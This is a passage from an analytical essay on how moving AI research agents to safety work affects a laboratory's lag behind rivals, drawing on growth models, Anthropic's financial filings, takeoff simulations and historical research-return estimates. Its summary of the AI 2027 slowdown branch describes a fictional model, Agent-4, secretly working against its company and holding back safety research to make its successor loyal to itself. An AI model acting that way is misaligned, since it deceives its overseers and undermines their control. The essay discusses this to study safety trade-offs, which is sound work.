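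In this example, the diverting laboratory catches up with its rival partly because the rival slows down. Fewer discoveries reach the rival, so both laboratories end up behind where they would have been without the diversion. Because a + b is above 1, this common shortfall grows even as the gap between the two closes. The gap matters more for competition between them, while the shortfall matters more to someone who wants the whole field to have more time for safety.

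In Burtsev's equation, the gap narrows because the rival depends on the diverting laboratory's discoveries, so the diversion slows the rival too. Receiving the rival's discoveries does not narrow the gap by itself, because they would have arrived without the diversion. If a = 1.2 and b = 0.3, the gap closes when both laboratories share their discoveries. If the diverting laboratory keeps its own discoveries secret, the diversion does not slow the rival and the gap widens.

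The equation leaves out direct copying, which would help a laboratory that is behind. Spillovers in the equation raise the speed of research, whereas a laboratory that copies a published training method gets a finished improvement. The further behind a laboratory is, the more of these improvements it can copy, provided it can find out about them.

### How fast advances have spread

The closest thing to a measurement is how far open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch AI estimate of about four months. A blog post by eido-askayo (2026), *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, reports Anthropic's June 2026 statement that many other AI companies might have models comparable to its Mythos class within 6 to 12 months.

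Both figures suggest that no laboratory has a capability to itself for long, though either head start is much longer than a 27-day lag.

Neither figure shows how large b is, because two laboratories that never learn from each other can also stay four months apart if they follow the same path and one started four months later. The estimates also compare released or announced models, whereas the agents that help build the next model may be newer and private. A four-month lag means a capability gap of a factor of about 1.4 if software efficiency triples each year, but about 7 if growth is 6 log units a year.

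Burtsev writes that advances spread between laboratories when they watch their competitors, exchange scientific information, reuse software and hire from the same pool of researchers. He does not estimate how much each contributes, and he lists transfer between laboratories among the quantities researchers still need to measure. The spillovers in his scenarios are illustrative.

Secrecy, by contrast, limits how far discoveries spread. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns investors that hackers or its own employees could gain access to company secrets, and that someone might take a job there under a false identity to get them. So the company thinks others would gain from what it keeps private. Theft could therefore spread discoveries, but the warning doesn't show how often it succeeds.

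Automation may weaken some of these links. Researchers take years of experience with them when they change employers, which AI agents don't do, and if agents make more of the discoveries, fewer people will know the details. Meanwhile, feedback inside each laboratory gets stronger. If a rises while b falls, the gap between laboratories could start to widen, even though their models have stayed close so far. Today's four-month lag is therefore weak evidence about the gap under fully automated research.

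### How progress pays for chips

The equations so far treat computing power as fixed or as arriving on a schedule, but a laboratory with better models can sell more and buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback loop in a model of a whole economy. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Automating research strengthens both kinds of feedback, and growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if together they outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

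Cunningham and colleagues point out that the output in such a model can also be the revenue of one AI company. They add up three routes by which a gain in capability leads to further gains:

- through better algorithms, as in the one-laboratory model;
- through revenue that buys training chips and data, which make models more capable without any new algorithm;
- through revenue that buys chips for running research agents and experiments, which speed up the search for algorithms.

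Progress is self-sustaining if the strengths of the software loop and the two revenue routes add up to more than 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory's software loop has a strength of 0.7. Its progress would slow down with a fixed supply of chips. If each revenue route added 0.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues say that companies are already using their growing revenue to buy more chips. They leave the revenue loops out of most of their calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because the larger economic loops are slower.

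The lag changes differently depending on whether revenue depends on the laboratory's own progress or on its position relative to others. Suppose first that revenue depends on the laboratory's own progress. While its agents are diverted to safety, the laboratory keeps selling its existing models and buying chips. When the agents return to capability research, it has a few more chips than it would otherwise have had at that level of software, which helps it recover some of the lost time. After that, its chip purchases follow the same path as without the diversion, only later, so the lag stops shrinking. Under steady growth, with λ = 0.5 and revenue that depends only on software efficiency, a 27-day lag settles at about 18 days. In the earlier case, where chips arrive regardless of progress, the lag keeps halving.

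The lag can grow if customers and investors favor whoever is ahead. A simple extension of the growth equation assumes that a laboratory with software 1 percent less efficient than its rival's gets η percent fewer chips. The gap then widens whenever r · (1 + η) is above 1. At η = 1, it widens for any r above 0.5, so a laboratory could keep falling further behind even with strongly diminishing returns.

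If the total supply of chips is fixed, the lag grows for any η above zero. At η = 1 and λ = 0.5, with software efficiency tripling each year, the lag doubles about every 15 months. A growing chip supply counteracts this. If the laboratories' combined stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the lag grows only if η is above about 1.1, though the gap can widen at values of η well below that.

### Whether money has followed rank

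The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which gives detailed accounts for its planned stock-market listing. Investors rewarded the company when it did well. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that it raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, passing OpenAI's for the first time, after it had moved ahead in several areas.

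Its customers also pay mainly for recent models. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue. The same article cites figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers. Open models, which are cheaper, handled more than half of the platform's text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

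The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of how falling behind affects a laboratory's revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and, going by press reports, $16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from about 147 percent to 45 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. He expects growth to pick up after the release of a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5.

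If that explanation is right, rank affects revenue within months. But thezvi also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and possible seasonal effects, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. Very fast growth also tends to slow down anyway. A laboratory that people considered behind still increased its revenue by $5 billion in three months, so if relative quality matters, it only slowed growth in this case.

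Funding has also gone to companies behind the leader. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in first place in June, largely because it had focused early on business customers, but warned that the lead could be brief because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Google can also use money from its other businesses to pay for research while it catches up. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, even though the two compete.

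The changes of leadership are evidence against a very strong reward for rank. If money and chips went mostly to whoever was ahead, the first leader should have kept pulling away. Instead, Anthropic, once the underdog, overtook OpenAI, and Yeni Şafak reports that none of the paid offerings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. Spillovers or different choices about what to build could also explain these changes. The record is consistent with a moderate η, or a larger one offset by other factors, but it is too short to estimate η.

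Contracts slow the response further. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their spending at any time, and that five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue. Anthropic's chip supply is much less flexible. One agreement with Amazon runs until 2036, and Anthropic has to pay for much of its contracted computing power even if it doesn't use it. It also had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June.

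A short diversion would therefore probably not reduce Anthropic's chip supply much in the same year, even if some customers left. The larger risk is to the next round of contracts, especially if a weak quarter comes just before the company negotiates them. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has warned investors that safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Anthropic relies on investors to pay for its next chips, so it has to persuade them to accept any slowdown before it knows how large it will be.

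## Simulations and scenarios of fast AI progress

The capability a laboratory gives up with a 27-day lag depends on how steeply its undiverted path is rising, and several groups have tried to simulate that path. Nearly all of them simulate a laboratory, or a whole economy, that never holds back. The exception is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a written scenario with a branch in which a company slows down for safety and loses its lead. From the others we can only infer the cost of a diversion, by taking the simulated path and shifting it by 27 days. (This is the lag from moving half the agents to safety for three months when λ is 0.5.)

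### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's 2023 model is the oldest of these simulations. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson guessed that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations, and training one able to do a fifth of those tasks would take 1/10,000 as many.

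At each step, the simulation calculates the share of research tasks AI can do and adds AI's labour to human research on software and chips. It then uses growth equations to calculate how much the added research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks in the next step. In Davidson's runs, AI went from doing a fifth of tasks to doing all of them about 2.5 times as fast as it would have without automation.

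He expected effective compute to grow more than 5-fold a year during the climb and thought 100-fold was possible. A 27-day lag means a gap of about 13 percent at 5-fold growth and 41 percent at 100-fold. Both gaps are modest because in this model people still do much of the research for most of the climb.

With Davidson's settings, his model projects that AI will first be able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a newer model by members of the *AI 2027* team, reports that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With updated data, his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

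### After full automation: Forethought's simulation

Davidson later worked with Thomas Houlden on the narrower question of how far and how fast software would improve once AI had taken over all AI research. Their results appear in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts on the day a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant. The scenario also rules out pauses for safety or for people to catch up with what the AI systems are doing, so no AI systems are moved to safety work.

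Four inputs determine each run:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Diminishing returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first input is how much faster software improves on the first day of full automation than it did in 2020–2024. Research labour has grown 900-fold, but a median speed-up of only 8-fold seems reasonable because the number of chips for experiments hasn't changed and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Forethought collected several estimates, most between 10 and 28, but chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements before full automation.

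The range for r comes from historical data on algorithms, with several judgement-based adjustments. It runs from values that imply strongly slowing progress to values that imply strongly accelerating progress, with about a 60 percent chance that progress speeds up at first.

The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. Forethought estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes roughly 10^24 operations and that the first fully automated researcher might take 10^28 to train, so software could become about 10,000 times more efficient just by matching human learning. Human learning is also far from optimal. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, far less data per connection than AI developers would choose, and much of that data is irrelevant to research. Allowing for this and for the physical constraints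 on brains, Davidson and Houlden estimate a total improvement of 10^6-fold to 10^16-fold. Effective compute has recently grown about 10-fold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. They call this input their most uncertain.

The last input, p, is the parallel-work exponent λ multiplied by the share of progress that comes from labour rather than experiments. Its median is 0.3, from a λ of 0.6 and a share of one half. At that value, halving the number of agents slows research by only 19 percent, so moving half of them to safety for three months causes a lag of 17 days. The range for p gives lags from 9 to 31 days. At the median p, the laboratory would have to move nearly 70 percent of its agents to fall 27 days behind in three months.

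The procedure itself is short. Software has recently doubled every three months by the measure used here, which counts an improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Dividing three months by the initial speed-up gives the first doubling time. After each doubling, the simulation calculates the next one:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

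It then lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling, and repeats. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from the ranges.

In about 60 percent of the runs, AI makes more than three years of overall progress, measured at the recent rate, in less than one year. In about 20 percent, it makes more than ten years of progress in that time. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

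A 27-day lag equals about 2.7 months of ordinary progress if three years of progress take one year, and 9 months if ten years of progress take one year. Progress can be faster still for shorter periods. In about 40 percent of runs, three years of progress fit into four months, and the lag then amounts to 8 months of ordinary progress. In about 10 percent, ten years of progress fit into four months, and the lag amounts to more than two years.

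These results hardly change if each new model has to be trained from scratch. In that variant, the laboratory uses some of its software gains to shorten its training runs, halving their length whenever the pace of progress doubles. This assumption is generous, because the gap can't widen as quickly if training runs have a minimum length, as Ord expects. In another variant, AI assistance builds up over five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent. Forethought suspects this is because the variant uses a higher r and a more distant ceiling to fit its earlier starting point.

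### A median run, 27 days late

The procedure is simple enough that the gap from a 27-day lag can be calculated directly. The lag stays constant, as it did in the growth equation. The table uses the median of every input and puts the ceiling 88 software doublings away, because 11 years of overall progress equal 22 years of software progress, at four doublings a year. These figures follow from the published equations but do not appear in the paper.

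| Time since full automation | Software doubles every | Gap from a 27-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 days | 7 |
| 5 months | 9 days | 9 |
| 12 months | 17 days | 3 |
| 18 months | 5 weeks | 1.7 |
| 24 months | 2 months | 1.4 |

In the growth equation, the gap kept widening when r was fixed at 1.2. Here r also starts at 1.2, but it drops below 1 after about five months, and the gap narrows from then on. The gap is larger early in the run than in the earlier example because software initially doubles every 11 days instead of every six weeks.

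At its widest, the gap equals a little over three doublings, or about five months of overall progress at the recent rate. That could matter a great deal in a close race, but a laboratory with a three-month lead would keep two months of that lead, and most of the gap would be gone a year and a half after full automation.

The gap is very sensitive to the initial speed-up, which the median run alone does not show. Doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole run twice as fast, so 27 days cover about twice as many doublings and the gap is roughly squared. The gap never exceeds 1.7 with an initial speed-up of 2, but peaks at around 5,000 with one of 32. The distance to the ceiling has much less effect on the peak, which rises only from about 7 to about 12 as the distance increases over its full range, from 6 to 16 years.

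The effect is more extreme when r is high. With r = 3.6 and the other inputs at their medians, most of the 88 doublings happen within 27 days. The undiverted laboratory would be near the ceiling when the diverted one had only just begun to climb, and the diverted laboratory would make the same climb 27 days later. But some doublings in this run take less than an hour, which is too short for any laboratory to train and test an AI model. The simulation is therefore least believable at the values of r where a short diversion appears to lose the most capability.

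### Runs for a whole economy and for several laboratories

Davidson and colleagues also simulate their model of a whole economy. They calibrate a simple version to recent trends in AI progress and assume that software research is fully automated, along with 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. In this simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that tasks that still need people do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

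If this path is taken literally, shifting it by 27 days would delay the infinity by 27 days, about 1 percent of the six years. When the undiverted economy was 27 days from infinity, the diverted one would be 54 days away, and the gap between them would then grow without limit. As with the growth equation, the last part of such a path can't be a forecast. The shift also overstates the effect of one laboratory's decision, because the other laboratories and sectors in this economy would carry on.

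*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a range of paths instead. Burtsev measures capability on a scale from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level competence, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Both positions are assumptions. Without any feedback from AI to AI research, AGI arrives after 24 years, a date he chose to fit expert surveys. He then changes only the strength of the feedback:

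| Scenario | Feedback strength | Time from AGI to superintelligence | 27 days as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 72 years | 0.1% |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 53 years | 0.14% |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 12 years | 0.6% |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.7 years | 2.7% |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 0.45 years | 16% |

The table shows that the same diversion can be negligible or can use up a sixth of the most important period, depending on the strength of the feedback. Burtsev says that existing data don't yet determine that strength, so we can't tell from the table which row to expect.

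In the last row, the whole transition from AGI to superintelligence takes 0.45 years, but Burtsev assumes that an advance takes half a year to improve AI research. All the AI help the laboratory gets during the transition therefore comes from advances it made before reaching AGI. If it diverted agents to safety on the day it reached AGI, it would lose their direct work, but the missing research would not weaken its AI researchers until after superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Diverting the agents half a year earlier would set the laboratory back more.

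Burtsev also runs three cases with several laboratories or blocs. In the first, laboratories share little and the leader's own feedback is at the threshold for self-amplification. Going from AGI to superintelligence takes 6.1 years. In the second, every laboratory is below the threshold on its own, but they share a lot, and the transition takes 2.8 years even though research effort is 20 percent lower. In the third, competing blocs put in 20 percent more effort and reach AGI first, but then need 4.5 years to reach superintelligence. The laboratories in the first case gradually drift apart because their feedback strengths differ from the start. A diversion wouldn't create that kind of difference, so the first case is little evidence of whether a 27-day lag would widen.

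### What the AI Futures model implies

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* simulates progress from today's agents to superintelligence. Its inputs include a laboratory's computing power and labour, the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and a measure of "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the simulation, AI first automates all coding, then matches the best human researchers in research taste, and finally improves itself without human help.

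In the last stage, progress can accelerate without more computing power or better coding if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*, about 38 percent of runs accelerate this way. The median run takes five years to get from full coding automation to superintelligence, and a 27-day lag is 1.5 percent of that time.

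Lifland's runs give a 26 percent chance that the same climb takes less than a year and a 43 percent chance that it takes less than three years. After allowing for what the model omits, such as automated chip design, he raises these to 30 and 60 percent. If the climb takes one year, the lag is 7 percent of that time.

The model treats research effort as taste multiplied by the rate at which the laboratory can run experiments. Every copy of an AI has the same taste, so sending half the copies to safety work leaves the taste of the remaining half unchanged. Once coding is automated, the rate of experiments depends more and more on the supply of chips for them, and less and less on additional coding labour. A diversion that leaves the experiment chips with the capability teams should therefore cause only a small lag. Lifland and his colleagues do not simulate such a diversion, but this result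 follows from how their model works. A small lag also agrees with Forethought's median p, which gives labour less weight than the 27-day example does.

This model predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the team's earlier one did, largely because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before then. Diverting agents to safety in the next year or two would therefore reduce capability progress by less than readers of *AI 2027* might expect. About three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again, including Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation, which had been late 2029. An earlier date means that the decision about diverting agents comes sooner, but it doesn't by itself mean that capabilities will rise faster after that date. Kokotajlo doesn't put much trust in the model's date for full coding automation,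 and he trusts its forecast of how fast capabilities will rise afterward even less.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its median date for more than 99 percent automation of AI research is late 2032. In most runs, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times more efficient by 2035. At the average rate of progress over the nine years from 2026, a 27-day lag would mean a gap of 6 to 14 percent in efficiency. This average understates the gap in the last years, when progress is probably fastest. Still, the model produces very capable AI within a decade without a period in which a one-month delay is decisive.

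### The slowdown branch of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario measures research speed with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress a company makes in one week. OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August. In September, OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4, and makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week, while DeepCent is two months behind.

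OpenBrain then finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against it, and in October a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to slow down. The company brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which quintuples its expertise. Once they have enough evidence, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to older models, and trains a replacement called Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Agent-4 could speed up research 70-fold, but Safer-1 speeds it up only 20-fold.

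A multiplier of 20 is about what OpenBrain had in July or early August, so by the start of November it is roughly three months behind its earlier path. By December it has lost its lead over DeepCent. It regains the lead because the President forces five other American companies to sell it most of their chips. This raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. In February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

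In the scenario's other branch, OpenBrain keeps racing and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The slowdown delays it by about four months, to April 2028, even with the additional chips.

This is much more than 27 days, mainly because OpenBrain gives up its best model, losing months of progress and continuing with weaker researchers. An ordinary diversion does not require this. If OpenBrain had moved half the copies of a trustworthy Agent-4 to safety work for three months, it would have been more than a month ahead of DeepCent, according to the growth equation with λ = 0.5. But this would not have helped in the story, because Agent-4 was holding back its best safety research so that it could make the next model loyal to itself.

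The other reasons for the high capability cost are choices by the writers. DeepCent is only two months behind and doesn't slow down when OpenBrain does. AI systems do all the research on both sides, so clever human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips, and a government transfer of chips can restore the lead. OpenBrain also solves its safety problem in about three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this branch makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and that they don't recommend it as a plan. They add that progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in their story. At a fifth of the speed, losing the same amount of progress would take much longer, and a rival two months behind would be much closer in capability.

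The branch is weak evidence about the size of the loss because it is a scenario written to illustrate one plausible course of events. Its most useful point is that safety work may reveal a reason to stop using the model that does the research. None of the simulations includes the resulting loss of progress, which could be far larger than the loss from spending agents' time on safety.

### Why ceilings let a follower catch up

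If software has a ceiling, the gap between the leader and the follower can't exceed the distance from the follower's current level to that ceiling. That distance shrinks with every improvement the follower makes. Once the leader gets close to the ceiling, it can improve very little, so the follower closes in even if it never does anything faster than the leader did.

*AI 2027* gives an example of how quickly AI could progress. Suppose the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4 has been halving every year, and AI then speeds up research 100-fold. The cost now halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten more times before it reaches a limit. With ten halvings left, the leader reaches the limit after 36.5 days. A follower that starts 27 days later is up to almost 170 times less efficient, but catches up 64 days after the leader's start. With only five halvings left, the leader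 reaches the limit before the follower starts, but the follower is never more than 32 times less efficient and catches up by day 45.

The ceilings in the simulations are less abrupt. In Forethought's model, r declines steadily from the start, so in the median run the gap begins to narrow a sixth of the way to the ceiling. In Burtsev's model, research becomes harder near the limit until the difficulty outweighs any feedback, and small differences between laboratories then fade. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the steady decline they assume could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before the ceiling because further progress needs huge experiments, which would close the gap early. They might also stay high until just before the ceiling, which would keep the gap wide for longer.

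In Burtsev's model, a new architecture can restart self-amplification, so a ceiling may also move. A leader that finds one first could open a new gap before the old one had closed. If the follower made every discovery itself on the same schedule, it would still be only 27 days late, but the capability gap could widen several times.

Catching up in software also requires that the leader not interfere with the follower. In the slowdown branch of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its renewed lead to attack DeepCent's data centre and slows Chinese progress by 40 percent. A leader might instead use a few weeks of superior models to win customers or secure the next year's supply of chips. In the median Forethought run, the gap is at least 3 for most of the first year, which is probably long enough to do any of these. A ceiling on software would not reverse the leader's gains, because the follower would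 match the leader's software but have fewer chips to run it on.

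## Historical estimates of the returns to research

The lag from a diversion depends on λ, and whether the capability gap then widens depends on whether r is above 1. Economists estimate both from historical data by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort to improve it grew. Almost all of this data comes from human researchers working with increasing amounts of computing power.

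### Two growth rates and a ratio

If efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, in computer vision, the branch of AI that recognizes objects in images, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by counting the people who published papers on computer vision and deep learning, and their figures imply that this number doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of effort, so r is about 1.4.

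Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method, and computer chess shows how badly it can fail. They studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with unusually good records. They used the rating gained with each new version to calculate how much faster a computer would have had to be to play equally well with the old software. Their measure of effort was the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, which gives a naive r of 2.4.

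They then fitted the full growth equation to 255 data points, allowing for random jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network. The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r was only 0.83. At that r, 23 percent annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19 percent annual growth in efficiency. In the fitted model, Stockfish improved faster than this because easier improvements were still available. The naive method overestimates returns because it doesn't correct for this faster early progress. The error is largest where λ is low, because growth then takes a long time to settle to a steady rate.

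If AI systems did the research, progress would accelerate with an r of 2.4, and moving agents to safety would leave a widening capability gap. With the fitted values, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6 percent longer than the last, and the gap would slowly narrow.

### Estimates from six fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) provides the best-known estimates. For the whole US economy, it compares the number of researchers with total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, which gives a naive r of 0.27. The paper's own method, which assumes a λ of 1, gives about 0.32.

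Erdil and colleagues re-estimated that figure and added estimates for several kinds of software. The table gives their results, with a standard error where they fitted a long series and a 90 percent interval where they had only an average growth rate.

| Field | Measure of progress | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Total factor productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is above 0 |
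| Computer chess | Computing time for a given playing strength | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Efficiency of optimization software | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Computing power for training | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Experience needed to learn a task | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Efficiency at solving logic puzzles | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

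The precise-looking figure for the US economy depends on the assumption that more researchers speed up progress at all. When Erdil and colleagues dropped that assumption, they could not rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13). Productivity and research effort had risen almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data were about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three unrelated years would have been. They conclude that anyone who believes the growing number of researchers drove American productivity needs reasons other than these data.

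SAT solvers are the only field whose interval lies entirely above 1, but the data behind that result are limited. Erdil and colleagues had no direct data on the solvers' efficiency over time. They assumed that it had doubled every two years, based on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Erdil and colleagues used a Bayesian method for the last four rows. They started from a broad range of possible values, with 90 percent of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and narrowed it using a single average growth rate for each field. One such observation can narrow the range considerably, but it can't show whether the growth equation fits the field.

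Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the same study, puts the most weight on chess because its data are best. It treats the chess result as weak evidence against acceleration. The evidence is weak because 0.83 is little more than one standard error below 1, and because chess engines are very different from language models. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning, the two fields closest to language models, include both widening and shrinking gaps.

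### Research that the counts leave out

The main problem is knowing what to count as research effort, and better statistics would not solve it. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because they saw no way to add up the research behind the electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had made it cheaper.

AI research has the same problem. Most language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a neural network. This idea draws heavily on computer vision research, which is missed by counting only papers about language. Counting staff and chips at the leading laboratories also leaves out the universities whose ideas those laboratories use.

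Omitting some research effort doesn't bias the estimate of r if the omitted part grows as fast as the rest. But university research has probably grown more slowly than research at the laboratories, so including it would slow the growth of total effort and raise r. In the vision example, r would be 2 instead of 1.4 if effort had actually doubled every 18 months. One could object that university ideas often fail on the largest models and should count for less.

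Leaving out computing power has the opposite effect. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and the laboratories' chips have multiplied faster than their staff. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, its computing power has grown by roughly 1.3 log units a year, its staff by 0.85 and its software efficiency by 1.1. If two-thirds of its research budget goes to computing power, a reasonable measure of research effort gives computing power two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third. Effort then grows by about 1.15 log units a year, and r is 0.96. Counting only staff, which is equally defensible, would put r well above 1.

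Effort may also respond to progress. People and money move into a field when it looks promising, so a period of rapid progress can attract researchers who did not cause it. Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to separate cause from effect in the chess data. They note that the bias could go in either direction.

The measures of progress are rough too. An average over ten years hides any change of pace, and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. Software can also improve much faster on one task than on another, so a single efficiency figure depends on which tasks it covers.

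### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to use these estimates to find r for AI research as a whole. It starts with the 1.4 for computer vision and a preliminary, unpublished Epoch analysis that suggested a value at least as high for language models. It adds a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. Such algorithms typically became 28 percent more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. That gives an r of about 4, though Forethought warns that this estimate should be treated with particular caution.

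Forethought then adjusts its estimate upward for progress that the data don't include. Better prompts, fine-tuning and tools multiply the benefits of better training algorithms, which could up to double r. Counting new abilities, and not just old ones achieved with less compute, could plausibly double it again. Forethought's best guess is therefore between about 1 and 4. That range would not be unusual for computing, since Davidson earlier estimated r for computer hardware at about 7.

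All of these figures come from periods when researchers' computing power was growing every year. Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2 for an AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips.

The adjustments are informed guesses, and they matter more than the statistics. Either upward adjustment could raise the chess estimate from 0.83 to about 1.7. The downward adjustment for fixed chips, which roughly halves the range, would lower the vision estimate from 1.4 to 0.7. Someone who accepts all the data could still conclude either that a gap would widen or that it wouldn't.

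### When the chips stay the same

How far r should fall when the number of chips is fixed depends mainly on how much experiments benefit from better software. In the laboratory example, agents would replace the staff, who have one-third of the weight. If better software enlarged the agent workforce but did nothing for the experiments, only that third of the effort would grow. The r of 0.96 would in effect become 0.32, and even the vision estimate would fall to about 0.5.

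Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments with such models on the same chips. Agents could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and learn more from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If all the experiments needed less computing power in this way, the estimate of r would not have to fall at all.

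The reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest model. A laboratory normally uses its efficiency gains to build a more capable model, and experiments at that new level need as much computing power as before. The two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which led to opposite conclusions on this point, both rest on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimate the elasticity of substitution from how each laboratory's mix of chips and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity, which is above 1 if labour can readily replace computing power, is 2.58 when the model counts computing power and −0.10 when it counts experiments near the size of the latest model. (A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.) The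 data did not show which version is right. The estimates also assume that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from one report about OpenAI in 2024.

### Algorithms that need scale

Growing computing power may also have produced much of the measured progress in algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the improvements responsible. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much computing power it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others from the literature for less than another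 factor of 10, which leaves most of the estimated gain unexplained.

The total is low partly because improvements overlap. Multiplying the individual gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined changes achieved only 7.9. A more important reason is that some algorithms help large models much more than small ones.

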